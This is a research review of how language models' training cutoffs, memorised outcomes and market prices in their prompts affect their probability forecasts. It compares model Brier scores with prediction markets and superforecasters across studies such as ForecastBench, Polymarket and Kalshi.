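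In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured what they call a model's effective cutoff for a source, which is the date of the version that the model's knowledge matches best. They collected monthly versions, from 2016 to 2023, of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and tested how well each model predicted the wording of each version. The RedPajama model's training corpus included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best predicted the versions from mid-2019.

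The gap came from old text in the corpus. More than 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023, because new web crawls pick up many old pages and the software that removes duplicates misses near-copies. Cheng and colleagues also tested *New York Times* articles, on models with earlier cutoffs, and found that the effective cutoff matched the end of the web data. Old text therefore seems to cause the most trouble where outdated versions of the same page keep circulating.

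A model may also have learned a newer answer and still give an older one. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) compiled roughly 20,000 questions whose answers had changed several times since 2000. LLaMa2, an older model with a cutoff in September 2022, scored highest when they graded it on the facts of 2019. They then trained it further on the 2022 answers to some of the questions and tested it on others, without mentioning a year. Its score on the facts of 2022 rose by up to 62%. They had chosen training questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly, so the training probably changed which year's knowledge it used by default more than it taught new facts.

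The effective date also depends on the method used to estimate it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 pretrained models on sentence openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether a past-tense verb was the more likely continuation. A model's implicit current year is the first year for which it was not. On average, this was off from the stated cutoff by 0.85 years, while the Wikipedia method was off by 2.71 years. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has a December 2023 cutoff, verb tense gave 2022 and the Wikipedia method gave May 2019. A researcher who wants to know how old a model's opinions are on some question would ideally count the training texts on that question by date.

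### Which way an inherited consensus should be wrong

Let T be the cutoff, c(t) the consensus at time t, and g(a) the share of the corpus's texts on a question that people wrote a years before the cutoff. If a model simply averages the opinions in these texts on the log-odds scale, its credence m is

logit m = Σ g(a) · logit c(T − a).

If the consensus has been moving at a steady rate of v per year on this scale, the sum simplifies to

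logit m = logit c(T) − vL,

where L is the average age of the texts. The model's credence then equals the consensus L years before the cutoff.

Suppose the press consensus rose steadily from 20% to 50% in the three years before the cutoff, and all the training texts on the question date from those years, with an average age of 18 months. The model would give 33%. If the consensus had instead fallen from 80% to 50%, the model would give 67%. An inherited probability should therefore be too low when opinion has been rising and too high when it has been falling, and the error should grow after the cutoff. If the rise in the first example continued for another year, the consensus would reach 61% while the model still gave 33%.

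By contrast, if a model weighed evidence and learned efficiently, a decisive trial published a month before the cutoff should change its credence almost completely, even if only a few texts mention the trial. But models often need many passes over a text to absorb it, as the experiments with implanted claims suggested, so a model that relies on evidence could also miss a recent trial. An out-of-date probability is therefore not enough to show that a model inherited the consensus. The best test questions are those where opinion and evidence moved at different times, for example where the press took two years to accept a result that specialists had published in full.

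### Models from different dates

An obvious way to test the cutoff's effect is to ask successive versions of a model the same question and compare each answer with the consensus at several earlier dates. No one seems to have published such a study for contested probabilities, although Douven's comparison with market prices at each model's cutoff comes close. New versions also differ in size and post-training, so a change in the answer may have little to do with newer text.

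Van Adrichem and colleagues did observe something similar within single models. OLMo 2's pretraining has two stages, which use different data. The researchers counted which verb tenses followed phrases such as "In 2021 there" in samples of each stage's data. The counts implied a current year of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The larger OLMo 2 model's implicit year moved from 2022 to 2024. The echo explanation predicts this shift, but verb tense is a matter of grammar, and a model could follow word counts for tense without following them for a disputed fact.

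Researchers have also trained models only on text from before a fixed date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces such a model for Polish, lists several families. TiMaGPT is a series of twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Their developers wanted forecasting models whose training text could not include the outcomes. Such a series would also suit a study of outdated consensus, because the models differ mainly in the date of their text. However, TiMaGPT can only continue text, so researchers would have to infer its credences from next-word probabilities, which can exaggerate the more likely answer.

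Other date-limited models have much earlier cutoffs. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on English text from 1700 to 1913. They gave it descriptions of 2,344 events up to 2025 and measured its surprise at each, meaning how low a probability it assigned to the wording. Surprise rose for events after 1913 but stayed fairly flat for the modern Llama 3.1 8B. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) got a similar result with a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. Its surprise at later events grew, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

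These results confirm that the cutoffs work, at least roughly, but surprise doesn't measure the probability a model assigns to an event. The description of a later event may contain unfamiliar words, so the model's surprise could be high even if it had assigned the event a high probability.

Keeping later text out is also hard. Scanned books contain modern introductions and library stamps, and some documents carry the wrong date. Despite filtering, talkie's answers included Franklin D. Roosevelt's presidency in 1936 and laws from his New Deal. Post-training can introduce more later information. For example, Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to converse with it. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by building TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in the historical passages they were based on. Training on a small old corpus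 also produces a weaker model. On a test of hard school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 28%, compared with 52% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model.

In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), people predicted how the model talkie would answer 12 moral questions adapted from Gallup polls and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The study excluded matters of fact, but the same design could test inheritance if it used factual questions or forecasts that pollsters put to the public at the time. If the model's probabilities matched the public's even where the public had been badly wrong, inheritance would be a likely explanation. For talkie, the dates would not match exactly, because the Gallup questions begin in 1936.

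### Models that misjudge the date

People can use a model only after its training data ends, so a model that assumes the current date is its cutoff is always behind. A reader who knew how developers release models would allow for the delay. In van Adrichem and colleagues' tests, assistants asked for the current year instead gave a year no more than one away from the year their post-training data ended. OLMo 2's answer came from post-training. The year it gave had varied with the prompt, but after post-training it was always 2023, the most common year in the post-training examples.

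In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and it insisted that the year was still 2024 (Storyboard18, *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*, 2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's pretraining data ended in 2024 and that it accused Karpathy of trickery until it got access to live information. The post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the model treating GPT-5 as made up and, in one chat, denying its own existence. These are anecdotes about one model, but the errors are in the predicted direction. A model that underestimates how far AI has come may also misjudge how soon the next advance is likely.

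A wrong date can change a model's probability even if its view of the subject is up to date. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening in any given year, and the question is whether it will happen by the end of 2027. At the start of 2027, the answer is 20%. A model that works from the start of 2025 would count two extra years and give 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Someone comparing that answer with the press consensus might wrongly conclude that the model had absorbed an older, more confident opinion. Questions with deadlines should therefore state today's date.

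### Why resolved questions mislead

Researchers like questions with known outcomes because they can score the answers immediately. But if a question resolved before the model's cutoff, the training text may contain the outcome. This contamination can make a model appear to have rejected a mistaken consensus when it has only learned the result. Suppose the consensus gave an event a 20% chance, the evidence at the time supported that figure, and the event happened. A model trained on reports of the event might give it 90%.

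Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that a model's forecasting skill cannot be identified within its training period, because any answer could come from either skill or memory. A model may have stored an outcome even if it fails to recall it when asked, so recall tests give only a lower bound on what it has stored.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) developed a test for the problem in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. The combined probability of "up" and "down" measures how strongly the model behaves as if it has memorized the answer. In July 2020 the camera company Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for medicines, and its shares roughly quadrupled the next day. From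 the name, symbol and date alone, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. Averaged over many companies, the measure stayed well above zero for years covered by the training data and fell almost to zero after the cutoff.

To find out whether this memory affects forecasts, Gao and colleagues also had the model judge news headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price. They then fitted

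Y = a + b·s + k·R + d·(s × R),

where Y is the next day's return, s the model's judgment and R the recall measure. If d is positive, the judgments predict returns better on the days the model seems to remember. It was clearly positive. Each step in the judgment, for example from neutral to good, went with a return 0.21 percentage points higher, and a typical increase in recall (one standard deviation) added 0.067 points to that. For headlines from 2024, after the cutoff, the extra effect was indistinguishable from zero. Forecasts of companies' investment from earnings calls showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

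The test requires next-word probabilities, which developers of commercial models often withhold. It detects contamination in a set of forecasts, but it cannot separate memory from judgment in any single forecast.

### Telling a model to forget

A simpler remedy would be to tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and about 470 resolved questions from Metaculus. About 200 had resolved before any model's cutoff, and the rest after every model's cutoff. The date in the instruction was 1 January 2023, before any of the questions resolved. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about as well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores between them. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps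 because the press covers elections and wars so heavily.

Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues found that more than 98% of the reasoning contained no reference to anything after the set date, but the advantage on the older questions remained. Models specially trained to reason referred to later events slightly less often, yet their advantage was larger, at 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the others. Outcomes can therefore influence a forecast without appearing in the written reasoning, and inherited opinions might too.

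Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether the newer questions were just harder by looking at questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but largely or entirely before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that resolved after both models' cutoffs, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead, with 0.21 against 0.23. Harder questions or a generally better model can hardly explain that reversal.

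Putting a date in the prompt also doesn't make a model reproduce the language of that period. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 imitated the style of that time much better than a present-day model did, though less coherently. Finding out what probabilities a model would have given in 2023 therefore requires a model whose training data ends then.

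### Three thousand Polymarket questions

Li and colleagues, a different team, gave six models only the wording of 3,000 Polymarket questions and used the knowledge cutoff to check whether the models' forecasts drew on memory of the outcomes. They chose the questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets, in nine categories such as sports, politics, weather and cryptocurrency. About half of the questions had resolved by the end of 2024, and the rest on or after 30 June 2025. The table gives the Brier scores.

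| Model | Cutoff used in the study | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved from 30 June 2025 | Gain over base rate in the later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.220 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.211 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.211 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.006 |
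| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.264 | 0.234 | −0.018 |

In the later period, a constant forecast at the base rate scored 0.216. Such a forecast scores p(1 − p), where p is the share of questions that resolved "yes", so p was probably about 32%. All four Claude models did slightly better, Qwen 32B did about as well, and Qwen 7B did worse. Newer or more expensive Claude models were no more accurate, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions. Accuracy varied more by subject than by version. Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports.

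These are not the newest models, and under the protocol they couldn't use the current information that a forecaster would normally use. Li and colleagues also had no market prices for comparison, so the scores don't show how much better a well-informed forecaster could have done.

The models did slightly worse on the earlier questions, whereas they should have done much better if they had remembered the outcomes. This is partly because the later questions were easier, as their outcomes were less evenly split. For Opus, the gain over the base rate was almost the same in both periods, 0.026 and 0.022. There was also no sudden change at the cutoff, even when Li and colleagues varied the excluded period around it from 0 to 360 days.

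This contrasts with the Metaculus questions, where knowledge of the outcomes helped a great deal. Many Polymarket questions are probably too minor to get much coverage in the corpus. Trading volume offers some support for this. Before the cutoff, Sonnet 4.5's score was 0.026 better on the most heavily traded third of questions than on the least traded third. After the cutoff, it was 0.019 worse. The other Claude models showed the same reversal, as one would expect if they had memorized prominent events and had trouble forecasting new ones.

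The boundary between the periods is too early for Sonnet 4.6, whose training data ran to January 2026. About 40% of its "post-cutoff" questions had resolved before its own cutoff, yet it did no better than Sonnet 4.5. Thin coverage of the last months before the cutoff may be one reason, although Sonnet 4.6 also failed to return a usable probability for almost a quarter of the questions.

### Shared consensus or shared ignorance

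The models' errors became more alike in the later period. Li and colleagues calculated the correlation across questions between each pair of models' squared errors, and the average rose from 0.42 to 0.62. Among the four Claude models it rose from 0.53 to 0.75, and between Claude and Qwen models from 0.32 to 0.53. For the two Qwen models it rose only from 0.51 to 0.56.

This could be evidence of a shared consensus. When models cannot recall an outcome, they might all default to the prevailing opinion in their similar training texts, and so all be wrong when that opinion is wrong. Li and colleagues prefer the explanation that the models hedge by staying close to the base rate.

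The first reading calls for caution, because shared ignorance alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose one model answers 20% to every question and another answers 40%. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16 when the event doesn't happen, and 0.64 and 0.36 when it does. Both errors are larger whenever the answer is "yes", so the correlation between them is 1, even though neither model's forecast depends on the question.

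Memory could also have lowered the correlation in the earlier period. If one model remembers an election result and another doesn't, the first has almost no error and the second may have a large one. After the cutoff, this difference disappears. The study treats both periods as later than Qwen's cutoff, so the two Qwen models would have remembered few results in either period. Their correlation hardly changed, which fits this account.

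But the Claude models did more than repeat the base rate. One component of the Brier score, resolution, measures how much the frequency of "yes" outcomes differs between groups of questions given different probabilities. For Opus, it fell from 0.048 to 0.034 after the cutoff. The square root of 0.034 is about 0.18, so the frequency of "yes" still varied between groups by roughly 18 percentage points around the average. The models' forecasts must therefore have depended on something specific to the questions, which could be evidence, inherited opinion or general knowledge of how often such events happen.

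Comparing errors only among questions that resolved the same way would help separate the two readings. Among the "no" questions, the imaginary models that always forecast 20% and 40% make errors of constant size, so their errors show no correlation. Models that shared opinions about particular questions would still be wrong on the same ones. If their forecasts also rose above the base rate on questions where the press had been confident, inheritance would become more plausible. Even then, agreement among Claude models might come from their similar post-training. The published correlations are consistent with all these possibilities, so on their own they are weak evidence of a shared consensus.

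### Current news against old training

Many assistants can now search the web, which might seem to make an outdated consensus harmless. Whether it does depends on how far a model moves when the news contradicts its training. On the log-odds scale, the weight of the new text can be written as

r = (logit m₁ − logit m₀)/(logit n − logit m₀),

where m₀ is the model's probability without the search results, m₁ its probability with them, and n the probability that the results express. If a model moves from 20% to 50% after reading news that puts the chance at 60%, r is about 0.77. A value of 1 means that the news has completely replaced the earlier credence.

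New text can change what a model says the current year is while an older assumption continues to shape how it writes. When van Adrichem and colleagues named a different year in the prompt, the models stated that year in 94.6% of cases, but their verb tenses implied it in only 1.7%. Further training on text with altered dates moved the implied year to the target in just one of eight models. If probabilities behave the same way, a model could quote the latest estimate correctly and still reason about related questions from the older one.

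In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models forecast each of 216 resolved Polymarket questions twice, once from memory alone and once after searching a fixed archive of Reddit posts. All nine models were older than the period tested. The archive returned only posts written before a set date, usually shortly before the market closed, so the searches could not reveal the outcome.

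Retrieval improved the Brier scores of eight models. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative gain, 23%, as its score fell from 0.234 to 0.179. These gains probably overstate the usual benefit, because the researchers kept only questions for which a language model, given the outcome, rated the archive's evidence as strong.

Retrieval helped most with sports and awards, where posts contained specific facts. It did the most harm in entertainment, where most questions asked whether a certain song would reach number one in the American charts. The answer was nearly always no. Without retrieval, the models stayed near the base rate from their training and were usually right. With retrieval, they found fans' excitement about a new release and raised their forecasts. Summed over eight models, retrieval changed 31 more entertainment answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

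Retrieval sometimes changed a model's confidence more than its answers. With search, Llama 3.1 8B got 91 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it, and corrected only 64 wrong answers. Its Brier score still improved from 0.250 to 0.230, because its wrong forecasts became less confident. An average score can therefore hide what happens on questions where the news and the training data disagree.

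None of these experiments yields a value for r. To estimate it, researchers would need to record the probability expressed in the retrieved texts for each question, along with the model's answers before and after reading them. They would also need to vary the quality of the texts, since r should be high for a match report but not for fans' predictions about the charts. A prompt seems to change a model less deeply than training does, so they should also ask related questions to see whether those answers change consistently with the new probability.

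## How model forecasts compare with prediction markets

A model's forecast can match a market price because the model learned the price from articles and posts in its training text, or because it copied the price from the prompt or search results. Only the first is inheritance, so the two explanations need separate tests.

### What a market price measures

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a $1 contract sells for 60 cents, the implied probability of the event is 60%. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that can expect to profit by buying, and their purchases push the price up.

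The price is not simply the average of what traders believe. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, cites a result by Charles Manski on this point. In the simplest case, all traders have the same budget, care only about average winnings and spend everything on the side they favour. At a price of c, a dollar buys 1/c "yes" contracts or 1/(1 − c) "no" contracts. Every "yes" contract needs a matching "no" contract, so if s is the share of traders who buy "yes",

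s/c = (1 − s)/(1 − c), and therefore s = c.

A price of 60% then means that 60% of the traders put the probability above 60% and the other 40% put it below, but we can't tell from the price how far above or below. The average belief would be about 36% if the buyers were all just above 60% and everyone else was at 0%, and about 84% if the buyers were certain and everyone else was just under 60%. Real traders are unlikely to be this divided, but we can't rule it out from the price alone.

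Prices also have systematic errors. For example, bettors tend to overpay for long shots and underpay for favourites. Vaticinus Research found that correcting such errors in one set of prices modestly improved their Brier score, from 0.056 to 0.047. Some of the "prices" in the studies below are crowd forecasts, because ForecastBench groups sites without trading, such as Metaculus, with the markets.

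### Whether models carry market prices in memory

Douven tested whether 15 models could match the market as it stood when their training data ended. He used questions from Manifold, where people trade with play money, and kept those with at least 75 traders that resolved between June 2024 and March 2026. This left 254 questions, and he used 208 of them in the comparison with market prices. He turned each question into a statement, such as "The US government will shut down on Monday", and asked the models how likely it was to be true, using only what they knew from training. Manifold records every bet, so he could look up the price at the start of the month in which each model's training data ended.

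The table gives the Brier scores for five of the models, including the lowest and highest ratios.

| Model | Cutoff | Model's score | Score of the price at the cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | September 2024 | 0.328 | 0.204 | 1.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.394 | 0.232 | 1.70 |
| Mistral 7B | March 2023 | 0.413 | 0.230 | 1.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.273 | 0.132 | 2.06 |
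| Gemini Flash-Lite | January 2025 | 0.377 | 0.143 | 2.64 |

The market price scored better than every model, although it was no more recent than the model's training data. On average, the models' scores were 1.95 times as high as the price's, where lower is better. Every model did worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better on the later Polymarket questions in Li and colleagues' study, scoring 0.189, so scores depend heavily on the choice of questions.

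The comparison is slightly unfair to the models in one respect. For the four models with the earliest cutoffs, about a quarter of the markets had no bets by the cutoff, so Douven used the opening probability, which the market's creator may have chosen after the cutoff. When he excluded these cases, the ratios ranged from 1.40 to 2.68 and their average hardly changed. Contamination favors the models, because some were probably trained on text that revealed the outcomes.

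To exclude outcomes the models could have seen in training, Douven also scored them on 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, later than every model's training cutoff. On the original 208 questions, the combined forecast of the five small models had a Brier score 35.8% higher than that of the ten commercial models. On the 94 later questions, the gap shrank to 8.9%, so much of the commercial models' lead had apparently come from knowing the outcomes. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth and Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth, though the sample is too small for a reliable ranking. The average forecast of all 15 models had a Brier score of 0.313 on the later questions and was no better than chance at ranking true statements above false ones.

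A formula trained on the older questions to combine the 15 forecasts did better, scoring 0.241, but this was only slightly better than answering 50% to every question. Nine of the models had negative weights in the formula, so a higher probability from any of them lowered the combined forecast.

Douven's study is good evidence that the models had not stored accurate market prices, which is unsurprising because prices change constantly and a web crawl would capture them only occasionally. It is weaker evidence about how close the forecasts were to the prices, because a ratio of two Brier scores doesn't measure that. A rough estimate is possible, assuming that the prices were well calibrated and that the models had no information that the traders lacked. The mean squared distance between forecasts and prices then equals the difference between their Brier scores, which puts the typical distance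 for these models at 35 to 48 percentage points.

Even a distance that large could hide a strong connection. Suppose prices are always 40% or 60% and are well calibrated, so they score 0.24. One model answers 5% whenever the price is 40% and 95% whenever it is 60%. Another tosses a coin and answers 15% or 85%. Their scores are almost the same, 0.36 and 0.37, and so is their typical distance from the price, but one model follows every price and exaggerates it while the other ignores prices altogether. A regression of the forecasts on the prices would separate them:

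logit m = a + b logit c,

where m is the forecast and c is the price at the cutoff. The slope b is about 7 for the exaggerating model and 0 for the coin-tosser. A model that repeated the prices would have a slope of 1 and almost no scatter.

Douven reports no such regression, but his data and code are public, so others could run it without querying the models again. Markets that opened after a model's training cutoff would be a useful control, with their opening prices used as c. If the slope were just as high for those markets, memorised prices could not explain it, because the markets had no prices before the cutoff.

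Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, measured distance from the price directly, though they used current prices and not those at a cutoff. They built the AIA Forecaster, a system of language-model agents, at the investment firm Bridgewater. In August 2025 they ran it on about 1,750 open markets without showing it the price. When the system could not search the web, the mean squared distance from the price was 0.091, or typically about 30 percentage points. When it could search for news, with the main market sites blocked, the distance fell to 0.052, or about 23 points. The evidence explanation predicts this drop, since traders read the same news, but some of the articles may also have quoted the odds.

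### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids contamination by asking only about events that have not happened yet. Every two weeks the organisers release a set of questions, some from prediction markets and forecasting sites and others from data series such as share prices. For each market question they record the price on the day they build the set, about ten days before forecasts are due. They run the same models with and without that price in the prompt, which allows a direct test of how much the models rely on it.

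In the 2024 round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.133 on market questions without the market price and 0.107 with it. The general public's median forecast scored 0.089 and the superforecasters' scored 0.074. The scoring somewhat favoured copying the crowd, because until a market question resolved, Karger and colleagues measured a forecast's distance from the site's latest crowd forecast. A model could therefore do well by agreeing with a crowd that later turned out to be wrong.

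GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of a model copying market prices. In autumn 2025 it led the other models on ForecastBench's market questions, although several newer models had joined the benchmark. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. They concluded that several models simply copy the price. Since they run ForecastBench, they were acknowledging that part of their own leaderboard revealed little about forecasting ability.

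The correlation alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100% (Dominus 2026, *The Copier Line*). Any forecaster who recognises that an outcome is nearly certain will be close to the price on those questions. The exact matches are stronger evidence, although a model could also arrive at 1% or 99% independently.

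ForecastBench now has two leaderboards. The Baseline leaderboard tests models without market prices or tools. Entries on the Tournament leaderboard get market prices and may use search, extra training or several models at once, so their good results can come from the prices, better research or both.

### What the price is worth to a model

Dominus, a pseudonymous author who published the method and code, reanalysed more than 423,000 resolved market forecasts from ForecastBench in August 2026. The benchmark reports accuracy as an index,

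index = 100 × (1 − √B),

where B is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Higher is better, and answering 50% every time gives 50.

ForecastBench's own baseline models had a median index of 51.5 without the market price in the prompt and 68.1 with it. Submitting that price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Without the price, the models were therefore barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, which fits Douven's finding that they hold little of the market's information in memory. Adding the price improved their scores in 29 of 30 paired runs, but the models' changes to the price made it worse on average.

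Dominus also tested 527 entries, including those from outside teams, and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. The test used the market price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as the price that the forecasters saw. The due-date price was ten days newer and slightly more accurate (0.077 against 0.084, where lower is better), so an entry that exactly copied the price the forecasters saw would also have scored slightly worse than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry was significantly better than the market.

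Among entries near the top of the leaderboard, up to 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. Dominus avoids calling this copying because outside teams don't publish their prompts, and a system could have used the price it received, looked up a newer one or reached a similar number through its own research.

ForecastBench publishes the forecasts from the paired runs, so researchers could learn more from them by treating the price as new text and estimating r, the weight defined in the previous section, for each model. They could then check whether r falls when the market has few traders, as it should if the model's deference to the market is justified.

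### Information added beyond the price

A forecast can be accurate and still tell someone who already knows the price nothing new. Vaticinus Research tried to measure what models add. It starts with a formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then adds the model's forecast:

logit P(yes) = α + β logit c

logit P(yes) = α + β logit c + γ logit m.

Each formula's score is the average, over all questions, of the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The information added is the increase in this score, measured in nats. If the forecast only repeats the price, the increase is zero.

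The calculation needs a correction because adding any variable to a formula, even random numbers, improves its fit to the data it was fitted on. With N questions, this spurious gain averages about 1/(2N) nats, or 0.01 nats for 50 questions. When Vaticinus Research subtracted the spurious gain, about three-quarters of the models' apparent contribution disappeared.

The remaining gain was about 0.001 nats per forecast over 25 rounds of ForecastBench from July 2024 to May 2026. A gain of that size would raise a market price of 50% on the actual outcome to 50.05%. Newer models added no more than older ones. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats, enough to raise 50% to nearly 55%, but that figure comes from a single round with 23 forecasters and 56 questions. On those questions, the gap between superforecasters and models had a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.177 nats, so its size is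 very uncertain. Part of the superforecasters' gain may also have come from correcting known errors in prices, such as the overpricing of long shots.

A model's near-zero contribution on this measure can come from copying the market price, from ignorance, or from independent reasoning that arrives at the same number. In the July 2024 round, models added almost nothing whether they had seen the price (0.0028 nats) or not (0.0008 nats). Models that had not seen the price could not have copied it from the prompt. Their forecasts were further from the price and less accurate, so they added almost nothing because they knew too little.

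Vaticinus Research builds forecasting systems, so it has a commercial reason to stress the limits of ordinary models. It also reports that systems with research tools, entered by outside teams, contributed slightly more (0.004 nats). The company treats this only as a hypothesis, because the effect almost vanishes when the best round is excluded.

### Forecasts made without the price

If models could only copy, their forecasts should be much less accurate than the market's when they don't see the price. Alur and colleagues tested this on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, varying whether models saw the price and whether they could search. They blocked the main market sites throughout.

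| Forecast | Price shown | Web search | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | No | 0.116 |
| Language model | Yes | No | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | – | – | 0.096 |
| Language model | No | Yes | 0.085 |
| Language model | Yes | Yes | 0.075 |

Without search, the model did worse than the market price even when it was given the price, as in Dominus' analysis. With search, it did better than the price without seeing it. So good research helped the model more than the price did, though adding the price to the research still helped a little.

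This comparison calls for caution because the sample is small and Alur and colleagues were evaluating their own system. Most of the events had also already happened, so search results could reveal the outcome. The team estimated that about 1.65% of search results did so, and excluding suspicious results barely changed the score on a larger set of questions.

On a harder set of 1,610 questions, drawn from 322 heavily traded markets in politics, economics and technology, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. The best weighted average of the two gave the system a third of the weight and scored 0.106, better than either alone. The system's forecasts therefore contained information that the price didn't reflect, even though they were less accurate. Vaticinus Research found a different result for ordinary models, and the obvious difference is that the AIA Forecaster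 could search well.

In a live test on 64 markets, where no outcome could leak, the model scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, while the market scored 0.111 (lower is better). The sample was too small to establish that the model with search beat the market, but the effect of search was very large. A model that relies on memory alone can forecast far worse than a constant 50%.

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, looked at when models do well. They gave ten models 150 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money, at five points between the opening and closing of each market. They withheld the prices and allowed search in half of the runs. Their measure of skill is

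1 − B(model)/B(price),

where B is the Brier score, so a positive value means that the model beat the price at that moment. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 scored +0.17 just after a market opened and −0.83 just before it closed. Three other models also beat the opening price. Over the whole life of the markets, all ten did worse than the price.

The skill figures from shortly before closing overstate the gap between model and market, because the price is often so accurate by then that a small difference in scores becomes a large ratio. If the price scores 0.02 and the model 0.036, the skill is −0.8.

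Claude's large disagreements with the market were right much more often when the price was near 50% than when it was near 0% or 100%. When Claude's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 points, it was closer to the outcome in 81% of the 68 cases where the price was between 40% and 60%, but in only 20% of the 81 cases where the price was below 10% or above 90%. Early on, when few people have traded, a model that can search may find information that the price doesn't yet reflect.

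Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the same markets appear up to five times in these counts. They filtered search results by date but, unlike Alur and colleagues, don't describe blocking market sites, so some models may have found older prices. But an older price would not explain why Claude did so well when it disagreed with the current price.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) instead gave every model the current Kalshi prices in its main test, along with the same news summaries. On this benchmark, called Prophet Arena, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market scored 0.187 over 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sports. The difference was well within the margin of error, and other leading models were close behind.

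GPT-5's scores were about as good as the market's, but a model that copied every price would also have matched the market. In a smaller test on 100 events, Yang and colleagues removed the news, the prices or both. Models with only the prices did almost as well as models with both, and models with neither did worst. The news mainly made performance more consistent. When all the information was available, the models' forecasts followed the price but were usually less extreme when it was close to 0 or 100%, as Llama 4 Scout's were.

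Because of this caution, a count of exact matches can miss copying. A model that reduced the log-odds of every market price by 30% would answer 89% when the price was 95% and 57% when it was 60%. It would rarely give the exact price, even though the price determined every answer. The regression suggested for Douven's data would detect this copying as a slope of 0.7 with no scatter.

Yang and colleagues also calculated the return from betting one dollar on each market according to the models' forecasts. GPT-5 had the best result among the five models they highlight, but its bets still lost money, returning an average of 94 cents per dollar.

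### The standing against top human forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning.

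The institute that runs the benchmark lists important caveats. It last collected superforecasts in July 2024, so comparing them with current systems' forecasts depends on a statistical adjustment for different questions. For Cassi, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are consistent with no difference. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

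Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this comparison sets improving models against human forecasts that are two years old. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the age of the human data is a real weakness. *Not So Fast* also describes the superforecasters as working largely alone, which is less fair, since Karger and colleagues report that participants could see and discuss one another's forecasts for roughly the second half of the nine-day exercise.

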